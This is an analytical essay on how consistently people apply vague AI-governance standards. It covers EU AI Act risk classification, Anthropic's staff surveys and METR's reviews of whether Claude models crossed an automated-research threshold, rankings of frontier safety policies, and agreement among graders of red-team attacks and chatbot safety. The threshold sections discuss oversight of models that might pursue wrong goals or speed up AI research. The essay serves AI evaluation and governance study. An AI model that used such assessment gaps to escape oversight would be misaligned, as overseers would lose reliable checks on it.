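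The phrase "significant risk of harm" comes in only at this point, through the exemption in Article 6(3), which requires a system to meet at least one of four conditions. The system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already finished, detect patterns in past decisions, or prepare for a later assessment. A system that qualifies by detecting patterns must also not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without "proper human review".

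Lawyers disagree about what these conditions are for. The Commission reads them as the whole test, so nobody estimates the risk separately. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) treats the exemption as a concrete risk assessment, in which the four conditions indicate that significant risk is absent but no general criteria exist. It also notes that the Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm but doesn't explain how to measure or combine them.

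Two reviewers might therefore be answering different questions. Software that files visa documents into fixed folders can pass the Commission's checklist as a narrow procedural task. A reviewer who estimates harm could still find that it poses a significant risk, because someone might be refused a visa over a misfiled document. The Commission's reading would remove this kind of disagreement if every authority followed it. But reviewers would still have to apply a vague word, because the same paragraph of the draft directs them to interpret the conditions narrowly and in light of whether the system "materially" influences the decision.

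Finally, a system that profiles people is high-risk whichever condition it meets. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. According to the Commission, whether sorting people by age or height counts as profiling depends on the purpose of the sorting.

### One shift-planning tool, two classes

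A small change in the data a shift-planning tool uses can change its risk class. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a 2026 study of German startups, suggests that such a tool might be low-risk if it relies on neutral quantities such as predicted customer flow, but could easily become high-risk if it uses employees' characteristics. According to Data Protection Report's summary, the Commission's draft similarly includes software that allocates tasks by reliability metrics in Annex III, but not software that allocates them by availability or location.

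Suppose a supermarket chain buys a tool that forecasts customer numbers and drafts next week's rota. Staff enter their available hours but often turn down shifts within them, so the tool uses past refusals to estimate how likely each person is to accept a particular shift and offers it to the person most likely to accept. A manager approves the final rota.

One reviewer reasons that the tool estimates availability, which the draft treats as a neutral factor. Its purpose is to fill shifts, and it doesn't score anybody's work or recommend anyone for promotion, so the reviewer concludes that it falls outside Annex III and is not high-risk.

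The other reviewer reasons that a record of refused shifts is a record of individual behaviour, and that the estimated chance of acceptance is in effect a reliability metric. Someone who often refuses shifts because of childcare will get fewer offers and earn less. On this reading, the tool is on the Annex III list. The exemption doesn't apply, because a specific recommendation about each worker is more than a preparatory task, and because predicting people's behaviour from their personal data is profiling. The reviewer concludes that the tool is high-risk and that the manager's approval doesn't change this.

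These reviewers have the same facts, and neither has estimated the risk of harm. They disagree about whether one number measures availability or reliability, and each can cite an example from the draft. The provider's brochure might settle the disagreement. If the provider promises there to put "your most dependable staff" on busy shifts, the case for reliability becomes much stronger, since sales materials are evidence of the intended purpose.

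A lot of money can depend on the answer. The appliedAI Institute for Europe cites research done for the Commission's 2021 impact assessment that put the first-year cost of compliance at €216,000 to €319,000 for one product at a company with 50 employees.

The two readings also impose different duties on providers. A provider that accepts its system is on the Annex III list but claims the exemption must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database, while one that thinks its system was never on the list has neither duty. If the maker of the rota tool decides it was never on the list, an authority may never learn that the tool's classification was open to dispute.

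### How many systems are hard to classify

In 2023, appliedAI made an early attempt to count the unclear cases. It classified 106 AI systems from a public library of business uses under the drafts of the Act then in circulation, mainly the Commission's 2021 proposal. It rated 19 systems (18%) high-risk, 44 (42%) low-risk and one possibly prohibited. The other 42 (40%) were unclear, so the high-risk share could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%.

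Some of the doubt came from descriptions that lacked detail and some from imprecise drafting. The 2021 proposal listed as high-risk software that allocates tasks according to personal characteristics, but did not define "task". appliedAI therefore could not rule out that a food company's chatbot that suggests recipes and explains how to peel a pineapple was high-risk, although it thought private use of a cooking chatbot probably was not.

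appliedAI expected companies to choose the high-risk class when in doubt, while its discussions with the European institutions suggested that most of the unclear systems could be low-risk. If both tendencies held, companies would be stricter than the officials supervising them. Gasiola and colleagues worry about the opposite. They warn of "risk hacking", in which providers choose methods of measuring risk that put their systems in a lower class. Either way, there would be a level difference between companies and regulators, though neither work measures one.

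The appliedAI Institute for Europe repeated the exercise on a larger scale under the final Act. It collected 2,451 uses of AI from the public materials of 628 German startups and classified each startup by its riskiest use. It could not classify 69 startups (11%), because the descriptions were incomplete or the class depended on how customers would use the product. One sold software that predicts the condition of lithium-ion batteries, and this software could be high-risk if it performs a safety function. Of the other 559, 142 (25%) were high-risk, 147 had only transparency duties, such as telling users that they are talking to a machine, and 270 were low-risk.

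The drop from 40% to 11% doesn't show that the final Act is clearer, because the two studies used different samples and methods. In 2023 appliedAI recorded a system as unclear if the wording left real doubt, whereas the 2026 reviewers chose the "most reasonable" class when they disagreed with a proposed label or with each other. The 2026 study also left out the Article 6(3) exemption because no guidance on it existed yet. Its 25% is therefore the share of startups that are high-risk through Annex I or would still have to be assessed for "significant risk".

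Neither study measures how often reviewers disagree. A team can agree that a case is unclear, and two reviewers who both find a case clear can still classify it differently.

### Seeing a label before judging

In the 2026 study, five language models classified each use, and a majority vote decided the label. Two experienced reviewers saw the result and independently checked every label. If both accepted it, it became final. If either objected, they discussed the case and settled on a class. The study could have measured how often the reviewers agreed about the models' labels, but the appliedAI Institute for Europe reports no agreement statistic. It explains that it chose not to use stronger methods because it wanted an exploratory map, not a regulatory certificate.

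Its comparison of the models' labels with the final ones is still informative.

| Label proposed by the models | Startups | Reviewers kept it | Reviewers changed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 197 | 142 | 55 (28%) |
| Transparency duties | 142 | 140 | 2 (1%) |
| Low-risk | 220 | 219 | 1 (under 1%) |

The reviewers changed 58 labels, moving 55 startups out of the high-risk class and none into it. The institute concludes that the models tend to overstate risk. That may be right, but the same pattern would appear if the reviewers checked high-risk labels more closely than the others. The institute also reports an accuracy of 89.6% for the models, which is the share of their labels that the reviewers left unchanged. A high-risk system that both the models and the reviewers missed would therefore count as correctly labelled.

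Seeing a proposed label first can inflate agreement between reviewers too, because both start from the same place. Take the earlier example of two reviewers who each flag a quarter of systems as high-risk and agree on 80% of them, for a kappa of 0.47. Suppose a model also flags a quarter and agrees with each reviewer 80% of the time. The reviewers now see its label first, and each accepts it without further thought on four systems out of five. On 64% of systems both do so (0.8 × 0.8), and they agree automatically. On the other 36% they agree 80% of the time, as before:

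$$0.64 \times 1 + 0.36 \times 0.80 = 0.93$$

Agreement rises to 93% and kappa to 0.81, which moves the pair from "moderate" to "almost perfect" on the usual scale, even though neither reviewer has changed how they read the law. Real reviewers would probably defer more on easy systems than on hard ones, which would make the increase smaller but not eliminate it. Reviewers can easily avoid this effect by recording their own label before they see the proposed one.

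### What happens when people classify the same system

*Tough Decisions?*, by Hanif, Constantino and colleagues, measured agreement, but under the 2021 draft, which had no Article 6(3) exemption. Sixteen people, seven with a legal background and nine with a technical one, sorted short descriptions of AI systems into four risk classes. Four of the eight descriptions were obvious cases that the draft dealt with, such as a spam filter. The other four came from published discussions of difficult cases and included a system that detects a truck driver's fatigue and plays a sound to keep the driver going.

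Each person classified four cases unaided, then the other four with a decision tree of 20 questions that leads to a class. The order of the cases rotated, so eight people judged each case without the tree and eight with it. Hanif and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha.

| Krippendorff's alpha | Without the tree | With the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, obvious cases | 0.32 | 0.44 |
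| Everyone, non-obvious cases | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Legal background, obvious cases | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Legal background, non-obvious cases | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Technical background, obvious cases | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Technical background, non-obvious cases | 0.16 | −0.03 |

All of these figures are well below 0.67, the minimum Krippendorff set for even tentative conclusions. The tree seems to have increased agreement among people without legal training on the obvious cases and reduced agreement everywhere else. On the non-obvious cases, where a company would want help, agreement among people using the tree was close to chance.

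Hanif and colleagues suggest that people with legal training already classified cases by intuition, and that using the tree made their classifications diverge. A tree also requires a definite answer at every branch. If two people agree on each of five unclear questions 90% of the time, they answer all five alike only 59% of the time. Agreement on the final class would be higher than that, because some different routes lead to the same class, but several vague questions can easily produce less agreement than one.

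The experiment is too small to settle this. Accuracy on the obvious cases rose from 65.6% to 71.9% with the tree, but the rotation of cases implies only 32 answers in each condition, so the improvement is just two more correct answers. Everybody also used the tree second, so practice and fatigue may have affected the results.

The descriptions were also very short. One non-obvious case was automatic transcription or enhancement of speech, with no information about who would use it or why. Hanif and colleagues themselves listed it as either high-risk or minimal-risk. Some of the disagreement on such cases must come from different assumptions about the missing facts.

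Schnitzer and colleagues studied people who did know the facts. They built a similar tree for the final Act, including the exemption and the profiling question, and tested it with employees of a global company. They watched 11 practitioners classify AI systems from their own work, then had another 67 employees use the tree on their own. The 11 struggled with the terms "AI system" and "safety component". Several also misjudged the Act's prohibited practices because they considered how someone might misuse their system rather than what it was for.

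In the second phase, 21 of the 67 had difficulty with particular questions. Nine of them named the Annex I question, which requires the user to know whether any of 20 product laws applies and whether that law requires an outside assessment. Their difficulty comes partly from a lack of legal knowledge, which training or a lawyer could fix, and only partly from vague wording.

The other 46 may not have agreed with each other either. In the insurance experiments by Solan and colleagues, people who read a term in opposite ways were often equally confident that others shared their reading. Schnitzer and colleagues had each practitioner submit one system, so we can't tell from the study whether two practitioners would have classified the same system the same way.

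*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher figure, a Fleiss's kappa of 0.69 among four raters, but for a different task. The raters sorted 87 requirements from the Act that apply to high-risk systems by whether each was mainly about a risk specific to AI, a company process or documentation. They did not judge whether anything posed a significant risk.

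They also had advantages that most reviewers lack. All four worked at the same institution and had backgrounds in AI engineering or research. They practised on 21 of the 87 requirements, discussing their differences and revising the written instructions until they reached a target level of agreement. They then classified all 87, including those 21.

Even so, agreement between pairs of raters ranged from 0.61 to 0.83 on the main classification, and fell to 0.46 for one pair on whether a requirement concerned an AI-specific risk. That category had the lowest agreement overall (0.61), while documentation had the highest (0.73). Judging risk is also the part of the raters' task most like classifying a system.

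### What the draft guidelines settle

The European Commission's draft resolves some of the doubts that appliedAI found in 2023. Of the 42 unclear systems, 13 fell under law enforcement, partly because appliedAI couldn't tell when a company that checks for financial crime acts "on behalf of" the authorities. Under the Commission's draft, an accounting firm that uses AI to detect money laundering because the law obliges it to acts on its own behalf, so its system is outside the law enforcement list. In 2023 appliedAI had classified a bank's system for detecting money laundering as likely to be high-risk. It was working from drafts of the Act, not the final law, but the example shows that a confident classification can still turn out to be wrong.

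Other examples of the exemption are clear enough to apply. Software performs a narrow procedural task if it sorts school applications by the grade applied for, but not if it scores or ranks them. Giving an official the relevant legal provisions is a preparatory task, but recommending a decision on the case is not. Data Protection Report describes a finer distinction in recruitment. An AI system that writes a job description from a recruiter's own list of tasks and qualifications can be exempt, but one that works out the qualifications itself from a general description of the job can't be exempt as a narrow procedural task.

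Cases that fall between the draft's examples are harder to classify. A tool that flags incomplete forms so that applicants can correct them may be exempt, while a tool that labels documents "useful" or "less useful" is not performing a narrow procedural task. Suppose a hiring tool marks every application that lacks a required certificate. One reviewer could cite the first example and call this a mechanical check for a missing document, while another could cite the second and call it a judgment that decides who gets an interview.

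The draft also explains some vague words with other vague words. "Proper" human review has to be "meaningful and comprehensive". A system that "improves" a person's work must not produce a "materially different" result. A minor module linked to a high-risk system can be exempt if it is "genuinely separable". These phrases rule out the crudest evasions, such as splitting a hiring system into harmless-looking pieces, but reviewers will have to decide what counts as "materially different" or "genuinely separable".

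It is not yet known whether the guidelines will increase agreement. Hanif and colleagues ran the only experiment that tested written guidance, and found that it increased overall agreement on cases the draft law had addressed but reduced it on the others. The Commission's guidance consists largely of named cases, so it could well have the same uneven effect, making the listed systems easy to judge but giving raters little help with the rota tool.

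### Agreement between national authorities

The appliedAI Institute for Europe warns that without clear guidance, national authorities may interpret the Act in conflicting ways, and it recommends formal coordination between them. An authority that disagrees with a provider's classification can reassess the system and order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules. It can also fine the provider if it finds that the provider misclassified the system to avoid those rules. So a provider with customers in several countries needs to know whether the authorities there would classify its system the same way.

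Every provider that relies on the exemption has to write down the system's intended purpose, the reason it is on the Annex III list, the condition it meets and why it doesn't profile anyone. To measure how often officials agree, officials from several countries could each classify the same 50 of these records, in a noise audit like those used on judges.

But each file contains the provider's case that the system is not high-risk, and officials would read it before making their own judgment, much as the startup reviewers first saw a label from the language models. The officials might then agree with each other only because they had accepted the provider's view. To avoid this, the organisers would have to remove the provider's conclusion and reasoning, leaving only the description of the system, and collect each official's answer before any discussion. They would also need to add some unregistered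 systems, since the exemption files leave out every system whose provider thought it was outside Annex III from the start.

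## Judging whether a model or a company meets a frontier safety policy

Companies that build frontier models also apply vague standards to themselves. Most leading developers have a frontier safety policy, in which they promise stronger safeguards once a model reaches a given level of ability, known as a capability threshold. The company normally decides whether a model has reached the threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, based one of these decisions mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The survey is close to a noise audit of an actual AI safety standard, although it wasn't designed as one.

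### Sixteen people and one threshold

A model would reach Anthropic's AI research threshold if it could do the whole job of an entry-level, fully remote Anthropic researcher. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and risks, a model that can do AI research might speed up progress so much that the company's methods of assessing risk stop working. If a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic must identify the main risks of the model pursuing the wrong goals and show that it has reduced them to an acceptable level.

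Anthropic had automated tests for ruling this out, but Opus 4.6 passed most of them. In one, the model made a piece of code run 427 times faster, well above the 300 times that Anthropic equated with 40 hours of expert work. So Anthropic asked 16 technical staff whether there was a more than 50% chance that the model could become a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months. It told them to assume some improvement in the model's tools and scaffolding, the software that helps a model work through long tasks.

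| First answer | Staff |
|---|---|
| Unlikely within three months (under 50%) | 11 |
| Likely within three months, with improvements | 3 |
| Already possible | 2 |

Anthropic then contacted the five who had not chosen "unlikely". Several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this one, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic reported that all five either had been judging "an easier or different threshold" or became more pessimistic on reflection. It summarised the final result as 0 of 16 believing that the model could replace an entry-level researcher.

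That summary was wrong about one person. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that one of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR thought it would be more accurate to report that fifteen people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not directly answer.

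The 16 people also weren't judging quite the same case, because Anthropic asked about an entry-level researcher "in their domain". An engineer who maintains servers and a scientist who designs experiments could give opposite answers and both be right. Some of the initial disagreement may therefore have come from differences between their jobs rather than different views of the model or the threshold.

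Choosing the respondents was also a problem. Earlier surveys had focused on the staff who used Claude most, but Anthropic thought their work might be unusually easy to automate. This time it surveyed a wider range of staff, while conceding that people with little experience of a model can't judge it well. Estimates of how much the model raised productivity were lower than in the earlier surveys, though they still ranged from 30% to 700%. Since the choice of respondents can change the estimates this much, a company could get a stricter or more lenient reading of the same threshold by asking different staff.

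### Why the second round doesn't measure agreement

If "likely" and "already possible" count as the same answer, 65 of the 120 possible pairs among the 16 people agree, or 54%. The 11 who said "unlikely" form 55 of those pairs, and the remaining five people form 10. Agreement of 54% is low, since even an 8–8 split would produce 47%.

Calculating a kappa would require more cases. All 16 people would presumably have said "unlikely" about a weak model from 2023, so a survey of several models might have shown that they ranked the models similarly and disagreed only near the threshold. The 54% describes one borderline case, the kind where the company most needs an answer.

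After the follow-up, the 15 people who answered agreed with one another in all 105 pairs. If the sixteenth person is counted as disagreeing with everyone else, agreement is 88%. Both figures are far higher than 54%, but neither measures independent agreement.

One reason is that Anthropic contacted only the five people in the minority, so the 11 who had answered "unlikely" had no equivalent opportunity to change their answers. One of the five changed to "unlikely", which raised agreement. If Anthropic had questioned all 16 and about one person in five had changed their mind in each group, two people would have changed from "unlikely" and one would have changed to it. The split would then have been 10 to 6, and agreement would have fallen to 50%.

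If some of the five misread the question and imagined an easier threshold than the official one, some of the eleven may have misread it too and imagined a harder one, such as replacing a good researcher with several years' experience. Anthropic would have had no reason to notice, because the eleven's answers matched the result it expected.

METR also thought staff might feel more pressure to give an answer implying low risk when a colleague asks them directly than when they fill out a survey. It had no reason to think Anthropic had applied strong pressure, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

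Anthropic's two explanations imply different problems. A clearer question might have prevented people from judging the wrong threshold, since they had read the standard differently. It probably would not prevent people from becoming more pessimistic on reflection, which is a change in the same person's judgment between occasions. Anthropic did not publish how many of the five fell into each group.

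Contacting people who seem to have misunderstood is still sensible, and it was a better way to settle the answer (adjudication) than counting votes based on a misunderstanding. To measure agreement as well, Anthropic could have sent all 16 people a clearer definition and collected a second set of answers separately. It would then have known how much of the disagreement came from the wording.

The result had little practical effect. Anthropic said it was in a "gray zone" and chose to prepare the kind of risk report that crossing the threshold would have required, partly to avoid relying on such a subjective judgment.

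### METR's review

METR reviewed the survey because Anthropic also relied on it in its February 2026 Risk Report, which concluded that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the report didn't give enough evidence to establish it.

The most damaging criticism is that the answer options were too coarse. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so a person who thought the chance was 1% and a person who thought it was 45% had to tick the same box. Even unanimous answers would have been compatible with a substantial risk. Kent's colleagues on the Board of National Estimates had agreed on the phrase "serious possibility" while having very different odds in mind, and this survey could have hidden a similar spread. METR recommended adding an option such as "very unlikely (<1% chance)", or letting people write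 any percentage.

METR also objected to the survey's framing. The title was "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" (ASL-4 is a stricter level of safeguards), and staff read at the start that their answers were a main input on ruling that level "out or in". The key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". A respondent could reasonably infer which answer the company expected. METR rated the framing, the selective follow-up and the small sample as minor issues.

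A more basic doubt was whether staff could answer such questions accurately. In a trial METR published in 2025, experienced software developers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, and staff at Anthropic could either overestimate or underestimate the effect. But if they share a mistaken impression, surveying more of them will make their answers look more reliable without making them more accurate.

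METR also objected to the inference Anthropic drew from the threshold. Progress could speed up dramatically without any researcher being fully replaced, if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people still chose the research direction. So although METR agreed that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research, it marked itself "uncertain" on whether this was enough to call the risk low.

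METR based its own conclusion on its tests of the model and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 had automated a risky field of science. Reviewers who check only whether they agree with a company's verdict would miss cases where the verdict is right but the evidence offered for it is poor.

METR's own labels also required judgment. It called an issue "significant" if it created meaningful uncertainty about a claim, and "critical" if it was severe enough to make METR disagree with the report's main conclusion. METR called no issue critical, but wrote that it would probably have called some critical without the outside evidence. A reviewer who knew less about the model could therefore label the same flaw in the survey critical rather than significant.

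METR (2026) published the review in May in two versions, an original and an update. The update left out two criticisms because METR expected Anthropic to correct the report. One was about the missing answer. The other was that the survey question described the scaffolding improvements as "modest" but the report omitted that word, which made the staff appear to have ruled out more than they had.

### A new threshold and a single judge

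By the time METR's review came out, Anthropic had changed the automated research threshold. The February Risk Report was Anthropic's first under version 3 of its frontier safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under version 3.1, a model reaches the threshold if it can either substitute for all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost or cause a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, for example by doubling the pace.

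In April Anthropic applied the new version to Claude Mythos Preview. It surveyed 18 people and again asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher. One thought it was already a drop-in replacement, and four gave it a 50% chance of becoming one with three months of work on its scaffolding. If these were five different people, 88 of the 153 pairs agreed, or 58%, which is close to the first-round figure for Opus 4.6, a different model.

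Anthropic did not follow up this time, but it suspected that a "clarifying dialogue" would have lowered the numbers, as it had in February. That may be true, but February's follow-up is weak evidence for it, because Anthropic contacted only people whose answers could go down.

The survey also mattered less, since replacing one junior researcher is a much lower bar than replacing the whole research staff. Anthropic's main reason for deciding that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold was that staff had used it extensively and it did not seem close to substituting for them, especially the senior ones. One person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, made this qualitative judgment based on talking to employees and watching them work. Anthropic believed the judgment was informed but admitted that its basis was hard to show to outsiders.

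When one person makes the decision, its inter-rater reliability cannot be measured because there is no second judgment to compare it with. The February survey was flawed, but its first answers showed that five of 16 colleagues read the situation differently.

"Dramatic acceleration" was harder to rule out. Anthropic measures progress by combining many benchmark scores into one index and comparing the recent rate of improvement with the earlier one. For Mythos Preview, the ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, mostly above a doubling, depending on where the analysts put the break between the two periods. Anthropic interviewed the people involved, attributed the gains it could identify to human research, and concluded on that basis that the threshold had not been crossed.

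Anthropic also checked several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself. The contributions were real, but smaller than staff had first thought or different in kind. Anthropic acknowledged that checking only positive claims introduced some selection bias. As in February, it had examined answers pointing towards the threshold more closely than those pointing away.

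In a survey, Anthropic staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI. Anthropic argued that this did not mean research progressed four times as fast, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. It estimated that the model less than doubled the overall pace of research. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, complained that there was virtually no public information about how Anthropic ran the survey. Without the wording of the survey question, outsiders can't tell whether two employees who answered "four times" meant the same thing.

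Anthropic reached the same conclusion for each later model. In June it judged Claude Mythos 5 well below the level of its engineers, and in July it found that Claude Opus 5 was not close to substituting for its researchers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, made the threshold somewhat more precise. A "competitive" cost now meant one within a factor of five, and Anthropic looked for a "sustained, AI-attributable 2× acceleration".

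| | Opus 4.6 (February) | Mythos Preview (April) | Mythos 5.1 (September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| To cross the threshold, a model must | Replace an entry-level researcher | Replace all researchers and engineers, or dramatically accelerate progress | The same, with cost limit defined |
| Staff survey on replacement | 16 people, five contacted again | 18 people, no follow-up | None reported |
| Main basis for the decision | Survey | Responsible Scaling Officer's judgment | Experience of daily use |
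| Decision | Not crossed | Not crossed | Not crossed |

By September, Anthropic had a new test called CoBench, which gives a model a snapshot of the company's code, logs and messages from a past date and asks it to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored below that. That threshold is a much firmer criterion than colleagues' impressions.

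But Mythos 5.1 also scored slightly worse than Opus 5, while Anthropic's staff found it somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic suggested that the lower score might be an artifact of the test, which could well be right, since the newer model tended to run shorter investigations. Still, Anthropic gave more weight to its staff's impressions than to the test where the two differed.

### Two verdicts on the same models

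In November, METR disagreed with Anthropic about an early warning threshold after seeing much of the same evidence. Anthropic had assessed the risk from automated research as low in its August 2026 Risk Report, and had given METR a private version of the report and a large amount of internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the threshold.

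"Plausible" is a weaker verdict than "crossed", and Anthropic had itself reported early signs of possible acceleration, so the two may have held similar beliefs. But a threshold requires a yes or no answer, and a small difference in belief can change that answer.

METR's estimates of Anthropic's rate of progress show how narrow the margin was. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's team spent 11 weeks on the question and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice the earlier pace on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. On a simple reading, AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one (the original pace plus 80% of the increase).

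Whether 1.8 counts as "dramatic acceleration" depends on how a reviewer reads the policy. A reviewer who treats doubling as an example of dramatic acceleration could say that 1.8 is close enough. One who applies Anthropic's test of a sustained doubling attributable to AI would find that it was not met. One who counts the total acceleration, whatever its cause, would find that it had roughly reached the threshold. Reviewers would still differ in these ways even if they all accepted METR's numbers.

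METR's estimates of the acceleration are uncertain. Lorica notes that they ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and that the estimate dropped to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's overall range as about 1.3 to 3 times. Reviewers who agreed exactly on what "dramatic" means could therefore still disagree about whether a dramatic acceleration had happened. The period also matters, because METR was estimating the pace in October, while the August report was about models from July.

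Outsiders can't settle the reviewers' disagreement from the published evidence. METR writes in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Giving both reviewers the same file made their disagreement easier to understand but did not remove it.

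The dispute continued with the next release. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted Anthropic's November decisions on biological weapons and, tentatively, on misalignment, but rejected its decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the automated research threshold. Mowshowitz, who regularly reviews these reports, wrote that such marginal judgments ultimately come down to "vibes", but granted that the results were usually good.

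More specific definitions may help. Mowshowitz observes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that by August Anthropic had replaced simpler statements of its thresholds with more detailed ones. A cost limit of five times prevents an argument over what "competitive" means, but it doesn't help determine how much of the acceleration came from AI, which was the difficulty in both April and November.

### Outsiders who grade the policies

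Other organisations grade the policies themselves, a broader task than judging whether one model has crossed one threshold. Jide Alaga, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed an early scheme in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). Graders give each policy a mark from A to F on seven criteria: credibility, robustness, feasibility, compliance, empowerment, transparency and external scrutiny. The rubric breaks these into 21 more concrete indicators.

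The first two criteria concern whether a policy would keep risk at an acceptable level if the company followed it. Graders can disagree about this even after reading the whole policy, because they must decide how much risk is acceptable and predict whether the promised safeguards would work. Transparency is easier to judge because a grader can check what the company has published. The suggested ways to apply the rubric are surveys, audits and Delphi studies, in which experts revise their answers after seeing the group's.

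SaferAI, a French nonprofit, used a much finer scheme in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). It scored 12 companies' policies on how fully they addressed 65 criteria and combined each policy's scores into a percentage. The totals ranged from 8% to 35%. SaferAI acknowledged that "partially" and "moderately" addressed can be hard to distinguish.

The unclear line between "partially" and "moderately" could easily change a ranking. Suppose the two labels are 25 points apart and all 65 criteria have equal weight. A grader who moved six criteria from "partially" to "moderately" would raise a company's total by 2.3 points. In SaferAI's ratings, Anthropic scored 35% and OpenAI 33%, so six borderline decisions in OpenAI's favor would reverse the top two places.

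Using many criteria reduces some kinds of error. If a grader's mistakes on each criterion are independent and typically about 20 points, they mostly cancel out and leave an error of about 2.5 points in the total (20 divided by the square root of 65). But a grader who is five points more generous on every criterion will produce a total five points higher, however many criteria there are. This is less serious if the same grader scores all 12 companies, because the ranking stays the same, but it matters if a regulator ever sets a pass mark.

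The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, had eight experts grade eight companies for the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, using evidence organised into 35 indicators. The institute publishes the experts' average grades, which, like the averages in Tobia's experiments, don't show how much individuals disagreed.

Comparing the two organisations' rankings gives a rough idea of how well graders agree. Both assessed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and both ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second. SaferAI ranked Meta third, Google DeepMind fourth and xAI fifth, while the Future of Life Institute's panel ranked Google DeepMind third, xAI fourth and Meta fifth. The two rankings agree on the order of eight of the ten pairs of companies, whereas random rankings would agree on five on average.

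Eight of the ten pairs match, and both mismatches involve Meta. The two organisations were grading different things, however. SaferAI scored what companies had written in their policies, while the Future of Life Institute's panel also considered their conduct, including current harms from their products, how they share information and whether they have a plan for controlling much more capable systems. A company with a fairly detailed policy and a poor record would do better with SaferAI than with the panel, even if both sets of graders agreed on every fact about it.

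## People who grade red-team attacks and model answers for safety

Company thresholds and policy rankings depend partly on judgments about what a model did on a single occasion. Before releasing a model, developers pay people to try to make it misbehave, which is called red-teaming, and a grader reads each transcript and decides whether they succeeded. Other graders score answers to ordinary questions or review the record of what an AI agent did on somebody's phone or computer. Developers use the results to train models, build filters and report how often a model behaves unsafely. The graders' task resembles applying a law or a frontier safety policy, because they must decide whether a particular case counts as "harmful" or "unsafe".

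Early studies found a lot of disagreement. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic collected almost 39,000 attacks from crowdworkers and had other people review some of the transcripts. The reviewers agreed only weakly about which attacks had succeeded. In 2023, Lora Aroyo and colleagues published DICES, a dataset in which large and varied groups of people rated the safety of the same chatbot conversations. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) reports that raters in DICES disagreed substantially and that their demographic characteristics predicted the disagreement. A developer could therefore get a different safety score for the same chatbot by recruiting different raters.

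An obvious remedy is to replace crowdworkers with experts. Jafari and colleagues tested how well experts agree with each other in mental health, where a bad answer can be fatal.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

The research team wrote 90 messages from imaginary users, covering ten risks such as encouraging suicidal thoughts, going along with delusions and punishing behaviour linked to ADHD. The messages varied in how serious the symptoms were and how openly the user described them. One user hints that an after-work routine has become "more... elaborate", while another says outright that he is drinking far more than he used to. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered all 90.

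Three certified psychiatrists, with 4 to 13 years of clinical experience, rated every answer on eight five-point scales. Two scales measured safety (the severity and likelihood of harm) and six measured quality. A written rubric described every level of every scale. For severity, 1 meant that death or irreversible harm was likely and 5 meant no foreseeable harm. The psychiatrists spent 90 minutes going through the scales, practising on other examples and discussing their differences. They then rated the answers independently, without knowing which model had written which answer.

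| Factor | ICC | Krippendorff's alpha | Mean, A | Mean, B | Mean, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
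| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

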